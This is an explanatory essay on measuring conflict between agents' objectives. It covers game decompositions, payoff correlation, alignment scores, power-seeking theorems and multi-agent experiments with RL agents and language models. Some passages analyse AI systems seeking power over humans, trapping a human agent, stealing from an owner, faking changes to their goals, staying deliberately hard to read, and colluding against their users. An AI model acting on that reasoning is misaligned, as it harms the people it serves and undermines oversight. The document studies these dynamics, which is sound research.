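| Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |

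If player one defects against a cooperator, the common part falls by 0.5 and player one's zero-sum part rises by 2.5. The total falls only from 6 to 5, although player two's payoff drops to zero. If both players defect, the whole loss is in the common part.

Player two's payoff is the common part minus player one's zero-sum part, so player two loses whenever player one's zero-sum part rises by more than the common part. In the ten-unit example, moving from (2, 4) to (6, 4) raises the common part and A's zero-sum part by 2 each, so B loses nothing. Moving on to (10, 0) leaves the common part at 5 and raises A's zero-sum part from 1 to 5, so B loses 4. B's loss is easier to calculate directly from B's payoffs, but this method shows that the total leaves out the zero-sum part.

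The size of each part still depends on how we compare the players' units. If we triple player two's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, the common part is highest when player two exploits player one. Kalai and Kalai avoid this problem by assuming that the players value money at a constant rate and can pay each other.

In one example, two hot-dog vendors choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first vendor earns $3 per customer and the second earns $1, and they share the customers equally if they choose the same place. Acting separately, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. If the second vendor goes to the airport instead, they earn $600 and $80, so the total rises by $280 but the second vendor earns $20 less.

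To decide who should pay whom, Kalai and Kalai first find the highest attainable common part, which is $340 each. They then solve the zero-sum part as a contest in which each vendor tries to outdo the other, and the first vendor wins by $100. Adding these gives $440 and $240, so the first vendor should pay the second $160. This requires a binding agreement. The method also applies only to two players, because the solution used for the zero-sum part does not exist for larger groups (Kalai and Kalai, 2011, *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*).

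The split can also help predict how learning agents behave. *Chaos of Learning Beyond Zero-sum and Coordination via Game Decompositions* (Cheung and Tao, 2020) studies a common algorithm that gradually shifts probability towards actions that have given high rewards. If the zero-sum part is dominant enough, tiny differences in the players' starting points grow exponentially. However, a variant of the algorithm is chaotic in the same way when the common part dominates, so chaotic learning is not itself a sign of conflict.

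### Payoffs that don't affect anyone's choices

Some ways of splitting a game to explain the players' choices can hide harm. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) first removes a "nonstrategic" part, the payoff a player receives regardless of its own choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, this part gives a player 4 if the other cooperates and 0.5 if the other defects.

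Removing it leaves each player with a payoff of −1 for mutual cooperation and 0.5 for mutual defection. Each player still gains as much as before by defecting, but mutual defection is now better for both than mutual cooperation, so the dilemma disappears. The removed part contained a loss of 3.5 for each player whenever the other defected.

Candogan and colleagues split what remains into a potential part, which works like a game of common interest, and a harmonic part, which represents conflict. The harmonic part of this prisoner's dilemma is zero. Anyone who used its size as a measure of conflict would conclude that the players have none. Candogan and colleagues are clear that the nonstrategic part leaves the equilibria unchanged but has a fundamental effect on how good they are for the players. (An equilibrium is an outcome in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.)

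Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2018), in *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games*, show that a game can be strategically equivalent to both a common-interest game and a zero-sum game. Suppose each player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. Each has the same reason to defect whether defecting also gives the other player 1 or takes 1 away, so we can't tell from their choices alone whether they are helping or harming each other. Hwang and Rey-Bellet find the same ambiguity in a standard model of three or more firms deciding how much to produce.

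### Correlation between payoffs

Correlation avoids the problem of units, since tripling a player's payoffs or adding a constant to them leaves it unchanged. It is 1 when the players' payoffs rise and fall together in exact proportion, and −1 when one falls in exact proportion to the other's rise.

Each player's average payoff over the four outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma is 2.25. Multiplying the players' deviations from this average and adding the results gives −10.25, while each player's squared deviations add up to 14.75. The correlation is therefore

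$$r = \frac{-10.25}{14.75} \approx -0.69.$$

The zero-sum part of the game accounts for about 85% of the variation in payoffs, which suggests strongly opposed interests. Yet both players gain by moving from (1, 1) to (3, 3), a joint gain that the zero-sum part outweighs.

Correlation can also be high when the players are about to harm each other badly. In the traveller's dilemma, two travellers each claim between $2 and $100 for identical lost luggage. The airline pays each of them the lower of the two claims, and if the claims differ, it also takes $2 from the higher claimant and gives it to the lower. Each traveller gains by slightly undercutting the other, until both claim $2.

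*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) gives a milder case in which two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a beach road. A car scores 6 on the motorway and 2 on the beach road, but if both take the same road, congestion lowers each car's score by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. The table compares these games with matching pennies, in which one player wins a penny if two coins match and the other wins it if they don't.

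| Game | Correlation | Average payoffs in equilibrium | Better for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | −1 | 0, 0 | Nothing |
| Prisoner's dilemma | −0.69 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Two cars | 0.15 | 3, 3 | 4, 4, by tossing a coin for the motorway |
| Traveller's dilemma | 0.99 | 2, 2 | 100, 100 |

Among these games, the one with the highest correlation is also the one where the players lose most by acting separately. Correlation measures how similarly the players value the outcomes, not which outcome they will reach.

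Correlation also gives every outcome equal weight, including ones the agent would never choose. Suppose A can choose between payoffs of (1, 1), (2, 2) and (−50, 50). A will choose (2, 2), which suits B well enough, but the third option makes the correlation almost −1.

*Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (2025) deals with this by first removing dominated strategies, which are choices that are never better than some alternative. It then calculates the correlation between the players' rankings of the remaining outcomes. In its model of debate, this correlation is always positive, so some cooperation is always possible. But the method fails for the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation is a dominated strategy there, so removing it leaves only mutual defection, and a correlation can't be calculated from a single outcome.

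### Angles and hackable pairs

Karwowski and colleagues use the angle between two reward functions to predict when one objective will start to fall. This angle is closely related to correlation, but it doesn't reflect limits on what is attainable. In the ten-unit example, A's holding and B's holding are at 90 degrees, as if they were unrelated. The correlation between them is −0.5 if we count every division of up to ten units equally, and −1 if we count only the divisions that waste nothing.

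All three figures describe the same two objectives. The angle is useful for comparing proxies in a fixed environment, but it can't show by itself whether one objective will harm another.

The hackable-pair test accounts for the attainable policies, but gives only a yes or no. A yes means little, since nearly every pair is hackable once agents can act at random. A no is more informative because it means that an agent cannot raise one objective while lowering the other, whatever the default. Both objectives could still fall together, for example if two people who wanted the same thing failed to coordinate.

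### Proposals for scoring the players' alignment

*How can we quantify player alignment in 2x2 normal form*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, began with a request for a number measuring how aligned two players are. Constant-sum games, in which the payoffs always add up to the same total, would be at one end of the scale, and games in which both players always get equal payoffs would be at the other. One commenter pointed out that a game belongs at both ends if the two players' payoffs are equal and the same in every outcome.

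One proposal was to find each player's best outcome for every choice the other might make, then count how many of these outcomes the players share. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player has two such outcomes and they share one, which gives a score of 50%. But the shared outcome is mutual defection, so the score comes entirely from a result that hurts both players.

Another commenter gave a counterexample in which the players can coordinate on (1, 0.5) or (0.5, 1), and get nothing if they fail. They share every best outcome, so the score is 100%, although each prefers a different one. If each chooses its favourite two-thirds of the time, which is an equilibrium, they average only a third of a point each.

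A more promising idea was to rank Bob's options by how good they are for Alice and again by how good they are for Bob, then compare the rankings. This gives the prisoner's dilemma the lowest possible score. Unlike correlation, this measure can give Alice and Bob different scores, which matters when an upstream farm can take a downstream farm's water but the downstream farm can do nothing in return.

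The commenter who suggested this thought that the score shouldn't depend on whether Bob cooperates. Suppose an AI steals from its owner because the owner can't retaliate. If the owner becomes powerful enough to steal back, both may decide not to steal, which makes the AI less harmful without bringing its objective any closer to the owner's.

The person who had asked the question preferred an answer by Vanessa Kosoy, which does depend on behaviour. It scores B by where A's expected payoff falls between the worst and the best that B could have caused, given A's choice:

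$$\frac{\text{A's payoff} - \text{worst B could cause}}{\text{best B could cause} - \text{worst B could cause}}.$$

If A cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, B scores 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. In the ten-unit example, where A could leave B with anything from zero to ten units, A's treatment of B scores 0.4 at (6, 4) and 0 at (10, 0), although both outcomes total ten.

The formula doesn't include B's own objective, so it measures B's conduct rather than B's incentives. Even in a zero-sum game, B could score 1 by deliberately losing. One commenter objected that we usually call an agent aligned because of how it would act across many situations, not a single result. Looking at the result is reasonable for measuring harm, though, and the formula would measure harm directly if it counted from the default outcome instead of the worst one.

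Another proposal compared the players' total payoff with the total if each could have its favourite outcome at the same time. This has the same fault as other sums, since (6, 4) and (10, 0) both score one half when that ideal total is 20.

### How much each player would have to care about the other

Another idea in the forum discussion, based on sacrifice, was to ask how much a player would have to value the other's payoff before it changed its choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator gains 2 and lowers the other's payoff by 3, so it would cooperate if it valued the other's payoff at two-thirds or more of its own. If the other player is defecting, cooperating lowers the player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 4, so a weight of a quarter is enough.

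*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) uses a similar threshold to measure how much altruism a dilemma requires. In the game of Chicken, the threshold depends on the logarithm of the ratio of the payoff from exploiting a cooperator to the payoff from mutual cooperation. This ratio doesn't depend on the payoffs' units, but it changes if we add a constant to them. The weights of two-thirds and a quarter have the opposite weakness, because they depend on how we compare the players' units.

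A low threshold means that a little concern for others would prevent the conflict, not that the harm is small. If player one could gain 0.01 by reducing player two's payoff by 100, putting a weight of just over one in ten thousand on player two's loss would stop it, but a player with no concern for others would still do it.

These thresholds are easiest to interpret with two players. For larger groups, *Coopetitive Index* (2025) measures whether a coalition tends to act together or split into smaller groups. It uses one probability distribution for how the coalition might divide and another for how it deals with outsiders. It extends a measure by Aleandri and Dall'Aglio, which covered only coalitions that either win or lose, to coalitions that can be worth any amount. The index measures cohesion, but a cohesive coalition may still harm people outside it.

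### Agents that act for other people

Sourbut and colleagues study people, called principals, who each delegate to a machine agent. They standardise utility functions before comparing them. In their experiments, they subtract each function's average over all outcomes and divide by the overall size of the deviations, which removes arbitrary zeros and units.

Individual alignment is 1 minus half the distance between the standardised utilities of an agent and its principal. It is 1 if they have identical preferences and 0 if their preferences are opposite. With the method used in the experiments, it depends only on the correlation $r$ between the two utilities:

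$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{1-r}{2}}.$$

Collective alignment measures how close each agent's utility is to the group's combined utility, giving more weight to agents with larger utilities. Calculated by the same method, it is about 0.08 for the prisoner's dilemma and 0.35 for the two cars. It also bounds the gap between the best average the group can attain and the average if everyone could have their favourite outcome at once. These averages are 4 and 6 for the cars, and 5 and 10 units for A and B. The gap for A and B shows a conflict that the total at any particular division does not.

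Maximising the average can still harm someone. If both cars would otherwise take the motorway and score 3 each, sending one to the beach road raises the average to 4 but lowers that car's score to 2.

Agents can also be well aligned with one another but not with their own principals. For example, two booking assistants might both be optimising for the same airline's profits and cooperate perfectly while their users overpay.

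Sourbut and colleagues use the traveller's dilemma to prove that collective alignment can be arbitrarily close to 1 while the group loses almost everything it could have gained, even if every agent has exactly its principal's preferences and always makes the best choice for itself.

Agents may cooperate perfectly and still give the principals the wrong weights. Suppose each principal's utility is the square root of the units it receives, and each agent ranks every outcome as its principal does. If A's agent expresses its utility on a scale three times as large, maximising the agents' total gives (9, 1), and B loses three of the four units it held by default. The principals' own total is highest at (5, 5). Sourbut and colleagues can therefore guarantee only that perfectly aligned and cooperative agents reach the principals' Pareto boundary, unless the scales also match.

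In simulated games with about ten outcomes, the principals' average welfare rose with both kinds of alignment, with each agent's competence and with the agents' ability to cooperate. Alignment mattered more than competence or cooperation. Sourbut and colleagues attribute this to how easy it is to coordinate in small games. Alignment was also much easier to estimate from limited data. To judge competence, an observer has to know what the agents could have achieved instead.

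In *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues also want to measure misalignment among many people and AI systems. They object that existing work often focuses on a single agent or treats humanity as a monolith.

### What a measure has to state

A score for a pair of objectives can't show whether one will harm the other, because harm also depends on the default outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, player two gets 0 if it cooperates and player one defects. That is a loss of 3 if both would otherwise have cooperated, but only 1 if both would otherwise have defected.

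How far each player pursues its own objective matters just as much. If only player one defects from mutual cooperation, it gains 2 and player two loses 3. If both defect, each loses 2. The payoff matrix is the same in both cases, so any measure calculated from it alone is also the same.

The attainable set matters because it determines what else the players could do. If the hot-dog vendors can sign an agreement and pay each other, the second vendor can move to the airport and end up better off, but the same move harms that vendor without payments.

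A more useful measure would show how much B loses for each amount A gains from a stated default. In the ten-unit example, if A uses the slack first, B loses nothing while A gains its first four units, then loses one unit for each further unit A gains. If A took from B first, it could reach (6, 0), where A has gained the same four units but B has lost everything.

We would also need to know what B does. If B claims the spare units as fast as A does, they reach (4, 6). A would then have to take more than two units from B to push B below its default.

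## Whether agents with unrelated goals come into conflict

In the ten-unit example, A and B value the same units, so one can gain at the other's expense. Suppose instead that A wants to photograph distant stars and B wants to plant trees. Neither minds the other's success, but both need land, energy and machinery.

Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that almost any goal gives an agent reason to pursue certain means, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, compare such an agent to a stranger, who probably wants health and wealth whatever else she cares about, because they help with nearly everything. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, mentions survival, resources, information and open options as other candidates for such means,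 and treats most of them as forms of power. If A and B both need power and there isn't enough for both, their objectives conflict even though they are otherwise unrelated.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent won't necessarily pursue everything that would help it achieve its goals. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An agent may also pursue power without pursuing it so far that others lose everything. Thorstad thinks the argument for catastrophic conflict needs the much stronger claim that agents will pursue power that far.

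Thorstad's example is slightly different, because a robber who cares about the bank's customers has a goal related to theirs. If A cares only about photographs, it has no such concern for B, and it will leave B's land alone only if taking it would do A's own goal more harm than good. Thorstad's objection is therefore mainly a reason to doubt that real agents will have such narrow objectives.

### A theorem about keeping options open

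Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of the argument for a single agent. They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest expected return that the agent can get from state $s$ with reward function $R$ and discount factor $\gamma$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and can't change that. The fraction in front converts the total into an average per step.

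Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that enters a shutdown state stays there forever, so its power there is 0.5, the average of one draw. If the agent can settle in either of two rooms, it picks the better one, and its power is about 0.67, the average of the higher of two draws. With three rooms, its power is 0.75.

A patient agent at a fork can choose shutdown on one side or either of two rooms on the other. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three final states in six ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, so heading for the rooms is optimal in the other four.

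The general proof pairs up reward functions. If a reward function makes shutdown the best state, swapping the rewards of shutdown and one of the rooms produces a function that makes that room the best. Swapping never turns two different functions into the same one, so at least as many functions make a room best as make shutdown best. Turner and colleagues extend this reasoning to any fork where one side contains a copy of the other side's options. In this sense, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions.

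The theorem assumes finitely many states, an agent that can observe the whole state, and a policy that is exactly optimal. The most widely applicable version also assumes that the agent maximises its average reward over the long run. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal. They also note that designers try to specify good rewards, so the rearrangements counted equally in the proof may not be equally likely.

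Even under these assumptions, the optimal action isn't always the one that leads to more power. In one example, the first road leads to three destinations, while the second leads more directly to only two of them. The first road gives more power, but the second is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions because it is the quicker way to either of its two destinations.

The theorem also leaves out B. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents, but say they don't yet formally understand whether, when or why this happens.

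Their definition of power can be used to estimate how much A might gain by taking B's options. Suppose A can already settle in any of 100 states and could add another 100 by taking them from B. If each state's reward is random between 0 and 1, A's power would rise by only about 0.005. But half of all reward functions would have their best state among the new hundred, so a strict maximiser would take them half the time if there were no penalty for doing so. A small penalty would usually be enough to stop it. If a few states were vastly better than the rest, the gain from extra options would be larger.

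### What the counting argument leaves out

Thorstad mainly criticises how the theorem counts options. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where agents can move around freely but never leave, and do nothing but count sheep. If Dreamland has 98 states and the rest of the world has two rooms, the best state is in Dreamland for 98% of rearrangements. By the same reasoning as before, most agents should choose to enter Dreamland and stay there forever.

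That conclusion would give designers an easy way to make agents harmless. If it is wrong, this is presumably because a sophisticated agent would see all 98 states as much the same. The number of states on each side of a fork would then be little help in predicting which side an agent will choose. Thorstad adds that an agent maximises its actual reward, not rearrangements of it.

These are good objections to using the theorem as a forecast. However, A can't photograph stars after a shutdown, so it has a reason to avoid one no matter how many states the shutdown contains. This simpler argument depends on knowing roughly what A wants, and the theorem was meant to work without that knowledge.

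Thorstad also objects to the inference that agents that seek power will cause harm. In the theorem, having power means being well placed to achieve one's own goals, and an agent could seek it to save the whales. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who agrees that agents may tend to keep their options open but argues that disempowering humans might reduce those options, since it could leave fewer agents to interact with.

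Tarsney defends a more limited claim. He drops the assumption that agents maximise a sum of rewards over time, and gives an expected-utility maximiser random preferences over final outcomes. He concludes that power is a convergent goal but that we often can't rank an agent's options by how much power they offer. For example, a boat is more useful if A's best site is on an island, and a truck if the site is on a mountain, so we can't say which gives more power without knowing A's goal. He thinks convergence is a better guide to behaviour when an agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome would be in the best possible position whatever it wanted.

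### Two agents with independent rewards

*Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022) describes simulations that add a second agent to Turner and colleagues' framework. One agent represents a human and the other a powerful AI, and both move around a small grid. For every combination of the agents' positions, the researchers drew a random reward between 0 and 1 for each agent. They drew the two sets of rewards independently, so the agents' goals were unrelated.

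The human agent learned the best policy for its rewards while the AI agent moved at random. The researchers then froze the human agent's policy and trained the AI agent to respond to it as well as possible. This order reflects their assumption that a powerful AI would learn much faster than people. They repeated the procedure with many pairs of reward functions. They defined an agent's power in a state as the average future reward it received from there, on the same scale as Turner and colleagues' measure.

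On a three-by-three grid, the correlation between the two agents' power across all the states was about −0.5, so states that gave one agent more power tended to give the other less. The human agent had the most power when it stood in the centre, where it had the most moves available, and the AI agent stood in a corner.

When both agents had the same rewards, the correlation between their power was 1. The human agent then had slightly more power when it was in a corner and the AI agent was in the centre (0.921) than when their positions were swapped (0.914), because the AI agent was better at pursuing their shared goal. In intermediate cases, the agents had the same rewards with some probability and independent ones otherwise. The correlation between their power stayed negative until the correlation between their rewards reached about 0.2.

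The researchers also used a maze with 31 open squares. They varied how far ahead the agents looked and whether both could stand on the same square.

| Discount factor | Agents can share a square | Agents can't share a square |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (short-sighted) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 (far-sighted) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

When short-sighted agents couldn't share a square, both lost power by standing next to each other, because each restricted the other's next move. This gave them a common interest in keeping apart, which made the correlation less negative. For far-sighted agents, the same rule made the correlation more negative. The AI agent had the most power in states where it could trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor. Evidence of this option appeared fairly abruptly as the discount factor rose above about 0.9.

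Harris and simonsdsuo call the general result instrumental misalignment by default, but the rewards were less unrelated than this suggests, as one of their footnotes shows. Each agent's reward depended on where both agents stood, so whenever the AI agent moved, the human agent faced a completely different set of rewards. Two people who each had strong, random opinions about where the other should stand would also get in each other's way. If the agents could have shared squares and each had cared only about its own position, neither could have affected the other and the correlation would have been zero. The results for agents that could share squares therefore come from preferences about the other agent, not from competition for a common means. The trapped agent in the corridor is better evidence for the original argument, because there one agent physically limits what the other can do.

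The human agent also could not adapt. Its policy was optimal only against an AI agent that moved at random, so some of its disadvantage may come from following an outdated plan. The agents could not communicate, pay each other or make agreements either. Harris and simonsdsuo describe their findings as existence proofs based on a few of the hundreds of experiments they ran, and say the AI agent's initial behaviour affected the results fairly strongly.

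Like the correlations between payoffs, these figures don't show harm, because they don't compare the human agent's results with a default. A more direct test would compare the human agent's average reward before and after the AI agent learns.

### Gains from specialising

Agents that need the same resources can also supply each other. Suppose each photograph A takes and each tree B plants uses one unit of energy and one machine part, and each agent can work nine hours a day.

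| Agent | Energy per hour | Parts per hour | Daily output alone | Daily output with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (photographs) | 6 | 3 | 18 | 21 |
| B (trees) | 1 | 2 | 6 | 9 |

Working alone, A spends three hours on energy and six on parts, which is enough for 18 photographs. B spends six hours on energy and three on parts, enough for six trees. A is better at producing both, but B can still be useful to A because A gives up two units of energy for every part it makes, while B gives up only half a unit. Economists say B has a comparative advantage in parts.

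If B makes only parts, it produces 18 a day. A can then spend five hours on energy and four on parts, which gives 30 units of energy and 12 parts. If B trades nine parts for nine of A's units of energy, A has enough for 21 photographs and B has enough for nine trees. Each makes three more than before, although neither cares about the other's goal. If A were three times as productive as B at both tasks, neither would gain from specialising.

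B is safe in this arrangement because it can refuse any deal that leaves it with fewer than six trees. Suppose instead that A can force B to work and take everything B makes. A then gets 30 photographs a day, compared with 21 from trade, and B gets no trees. A will do this if controlling B reduces A's total by fewer than nine photographs a day.

If A can seize one day's parts but B then stops working, A gets 30 photographs on the first day and 18 on every later day. Compared with trading, it gains nine on the first day and loses three a day afterwards, so it prefers trade if its discount factor is above 0.75. Caring more about the future makes trade more attractive here, whereas in the maze it made trapping the other agent more attractive. But if A could replace B's workshop with a second one of its own, it would make 36 photographs a day, and the more it cared about the future, the more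 it would gain by removing B.

Trade therefore protects B only if B can refuse to trade and A can't easily take or replace what B has. Even then, the agents may eventually run out of something neither can produce, such as land. Whatever one of them uses then leaves less for the other, as in the discussion of Armstrong's essay.

### Bargains that both sides want but can't reach

When A and B do dispute a fixed resource, fighting wastes some of it, which gives them a reason to settle. Suppose they dispute ten units, A has a 60% chance of winning them all, and each side would lose one unit by fighting. On average, A would end up with five units and B with three. Both would therefore do better to agree on any division that gives A more than five units and less than seven.

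They may still fight if one of them can't make a binding promise. Suppose the resource yields ten units a year for five years, and a fight now would decide who gets all 50. With the same odds and costs as before, A can expect 29 units from fighting and B can expect 19. Both would do better by agreeing that A gets six units a year and B gets four, for totals of 30 and 20. But suppose A will be strong enough from the second year onwards to take everything at no cost, and can't bind itself not to. Even if A gives B all ten units in the first year, B can't count on getting any more, so B prefers to fight now for an expected 19.

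Miller and colleagues describe a solution in which an AI changes its own utility function so that it no longer wants to break the agreement. Judged by its original goals, the change would be worthwhile if it persuaded others to treat the AI better, which would require them to be able to verify it. An AI that could fake the change would do even better. The ability to change may also make reputation less useful, because an AI that had broken a promise could rewrite itself to regain trust.

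The same ability can make bargaining fail. In another of their examples, two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one agent had visibly changed itself so that it would rather get nothing than less than $80, it would probably get $80. If both agents had made this change, neither would get anything.

Private information can also prevent a settlement. Suppose that A is either strong, with a 90% chance of winning the ten units, or weak, with a 30% chance. A knows which it is, but B considers them equally likely. Fighting takes one unit from each side, so a strong A would accept about eight units and a weak A about two. If B offers eight, A always accepts and B keeps two. If B offers two, a weak A accepts and B keeps eight, but a strong A fights and B gets nothing on average. The low offer therefore leaves B with an average of four units, compared with two from the high offer,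 so B makes the low offer and they fight half the time. If B knew that A was strong, it could offer eight and avoid the fight. A strong A can't prevent the fight by announcing its strength, because a weak A would make the same announcement.

Being unable to lie would make such announcements believable, but it can also leave an agent worse off. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves a strong castle alone, destroys a weak one, and raids only the surrounding fields if it doesn't know which it faces. An AI that can't lie will announce that the castle is strong whenever that is true, so the attacker can infer from silence that the castle is weak. Suppose the AI loses 10 in a raid and 100 if the castle is destroyed. An AI known to lie always loses 10, while one that can't lie loses 50 on average. Agents may therefore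 have good reason to remain hard to read, even though this sometimes leads to fights that nobody wants.

### Treating others well to win allies

Competition can also give agents a reason to care about one another. Miller and colleagues argue that, other things being equal, anyone choosing an ally would prefer the one that cares most about treating its allies well. An agent that needs allies may therefore start to value them. For example, an agent that wants only paperclips and one that wants only thumbtacks might both change their utility functions to weight paperclips and thumbtacks equally. If this lets them work together, the world may end up with more of both.

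How much an agent changes its goal depends on how powerful its rivals are. If it is by far the most powerful agent, it has no reason to change its goal. If it faces a few agents that could hurt it, it will probably change its goal somewhat. Miller and colleagues also consider an environment with many equally advanced agents, where any agent that falls slightly behind dies. Each agent then has to give up almost all of its original goal to gain an advantage in dealing with the others, unless they can agree to limit these changes. The surviving agents might cooperate well but achieve little of what they originally wanted.

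An alliance can also lead a member to work against its original goal. Suppose a third, powerful agent loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless the two allies adopt its values. The allies now care equally about both products, so they may agree in return for a huge number of thumbtacks. The agent that originally wanted only paperclips then helps to eliminate them. Miller and colleagues suggest that it should have made its first change of values conditional on never accepting another that was worse by its original standard. That would protect its goal but make it a less trustworthy ally.

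This argument is speculative, and it gives agents a reason to treat useful allies well, but not everyone else. It doesn't protect an agent too weak to help or hurt the others. The same competition could also lead agents to value revenge, since a reputation for it deters attacks.

### Evidence that would favour each side

The argument from shared means and the argument from trade both imply that A will harm B if A can take what B has with little loss to itself and doesn't need B afterwards. Both are also consistent with cooperation if A and B are about equally strong and can make binding agreements. They differ on how often real agents are in each position, and on whether agents that could cooperate will.

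To test this, researchers could give agents rewards that depend only on their own results, let them trade, and vary how hard it is to take from each other. If the weaker agent often ended up worse off than it would have been without the stronger one, even when taking was hard and agreements were enforceable, that would support the view that unrelated goals lead to conflict by default. If harm mostly disappeared once agreements were enforceable, that would suggest conflict comes mainly from failed bargains. The strongest evidence for peaceful coexistence would be a dominant agent that kept trading with a weaker one when taking was easy and the weaker agent was no longer useful. The argument from trade doesn't predict this, so it would suggest that the dominant agent's goals weren't entirely unrelated to the other's. Trials with trained agents and language models have begun to vary some of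 these conditions.

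## What experiments with several AI agents show

In 2017, DeepMind researchers published two studies in which agents learned to collect apples from a shared supply and earned reward only for the apples they picked themselves. Their rewards did not depend on other agents' positions, which had complicated the simulations with independently drawn rewards, so any conflict had to be about the apples.

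### Fighting over scarce apples

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, put two agents on a grid where each apple gave a reward of 1. Each agent could also fire a beam, and two hits removed the other agent from the game for a while. The agents' objectives were competing rather than antagonistic, because firing earned no reward in itself and an agent's only reason to fire was to have the apples to itself.

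The researchers varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a removed agent stayed away. After 40 million training steps, agents fired more often where apples were scarce or removals were long. Far-sighted agents were generally more aggressive, but even they didn't learn to fire when apples grew back faster than one agent could pick them, because an agent then gained nothing by removing its rival.

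Scarcity could therefore set agents against each other even when their preferences weren't opposed, which is some evidence against the view that opposed preferences matter more than scarcity. But these agents couldn't talk, trade or make agreements, so the experiment left out most of the ways Armstrong expects people with limited resources to all benefit.

The rate of firing measures aggression, not harm, so Leibo and colleagues matched aggressive policies against peaceful ones and recorded the rewards. Most of the dilemmas they found were prisoner's dilemmas, in which a peaceful agent earns less than under mutual peace if its rival turns aggressive, and both earn less if both do.

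In a game where agents picked apples and could fire at rivals, agents with larger neural networks fired more, because aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In a second game, where two wolves earned more by catching their prey together, larger networks made the agents more cooperative, because hunting together was the harder skill. Greater capability seems to favour whichever behaviour is harder to learn, so it could make conflict more or less likely.

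### A shared stock that runs out

In the other 2017 study, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues' *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, the apples could run out. They grew back faster when more apples were nearby, and not at all once agents had stripped an area bare. Agents could again fire a beam, which removed any agent it hit for 25 steps.

The researchers argued that no single number could describe how such a group was doing, and used four. Efficiency is the group's total reward per step. Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their rewards, which is early if the stock runs out. Peace is the average number of agents in play and not removed by a beam. Equality is based on the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality:

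$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|R_i - R_j|}{2N\sum_{i} R_i},$$

where $R_i$ is agent $i$'s total reward and $N$ is the number of agents.

In the ten-unit example, (6, 4) and (10, 0) have the same total, but equality is 0.9 in the first and 0.5 in the second. Equality therefore shows a conflict that the total doesn't, but it doesn't measure harm. If A and B moved from (2, 4) to (3, 3), equality would rise from 0.83 to 1 even though B lost a unit.

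At the start of training the agents moved at random and collected plenty of apples. They then learned to harvest faster, and after about 900 rounds they were stripping the map before the apples could grow back. At the low point they collected less than half as many apples as they had by moving at random, so optimisation by every agent had left the group worse off than if none had learned anything. An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably, so the loss came from the agents' effect on one another.

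From about round 1,500, efficiency and sustainability recovered, eventually rising slightly above their starting levels, while peace continued to decline. The agents had learned to keep others away from the apples by firing at them, and the stock survived because fewer agents were harvesting at any time. Someone who saw only the efficiency score might conclude that the agents had learned restraint. When the beam was disabled, the agents learned much less sustainable policies.

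The agents first fired when apples were very scarce, but as training continued they fired even when apples were more and more plentiful. Scarcity may start a conflict that continues without it. Late in training, each agent did better by firing, whatever the others did, although the group's average reward was highest when seven agents did not fire.

Agents that could keep others out also gained more. When only one agent in twelve could fire, it took over a territory, harvested it sustainably and collected more than the others, which generally exhausted the apples on the rest of the map. When all the agents could fire, rewards were more unequal on maps with walled regions that had a single entrance, because one agent could guard a region and keep most of its apples.

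### Language models sharing a lake

Later studies replaced trained agents with language models, which can discuss what to do. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The agents then see one another's catches and talk, and the remaining stock doubles, up to the 100-ton limit. If fewer than five tons remain, the stock collapses. Two other scenarios, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same arithmetic.

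If each agent catches ten tons a month, the stock returns to 100 tons each month, and each agent has caught 120 tons after a year. If they empty the lake in the first month, each gets 20 tons. The table shows averages over 15 runs, five for each scenario.

| Model | Runs that lasted all 12 months | Months survived | Gain per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 | 58.5 |
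| GPT-4-turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0% | 1.0 | 20.0 |

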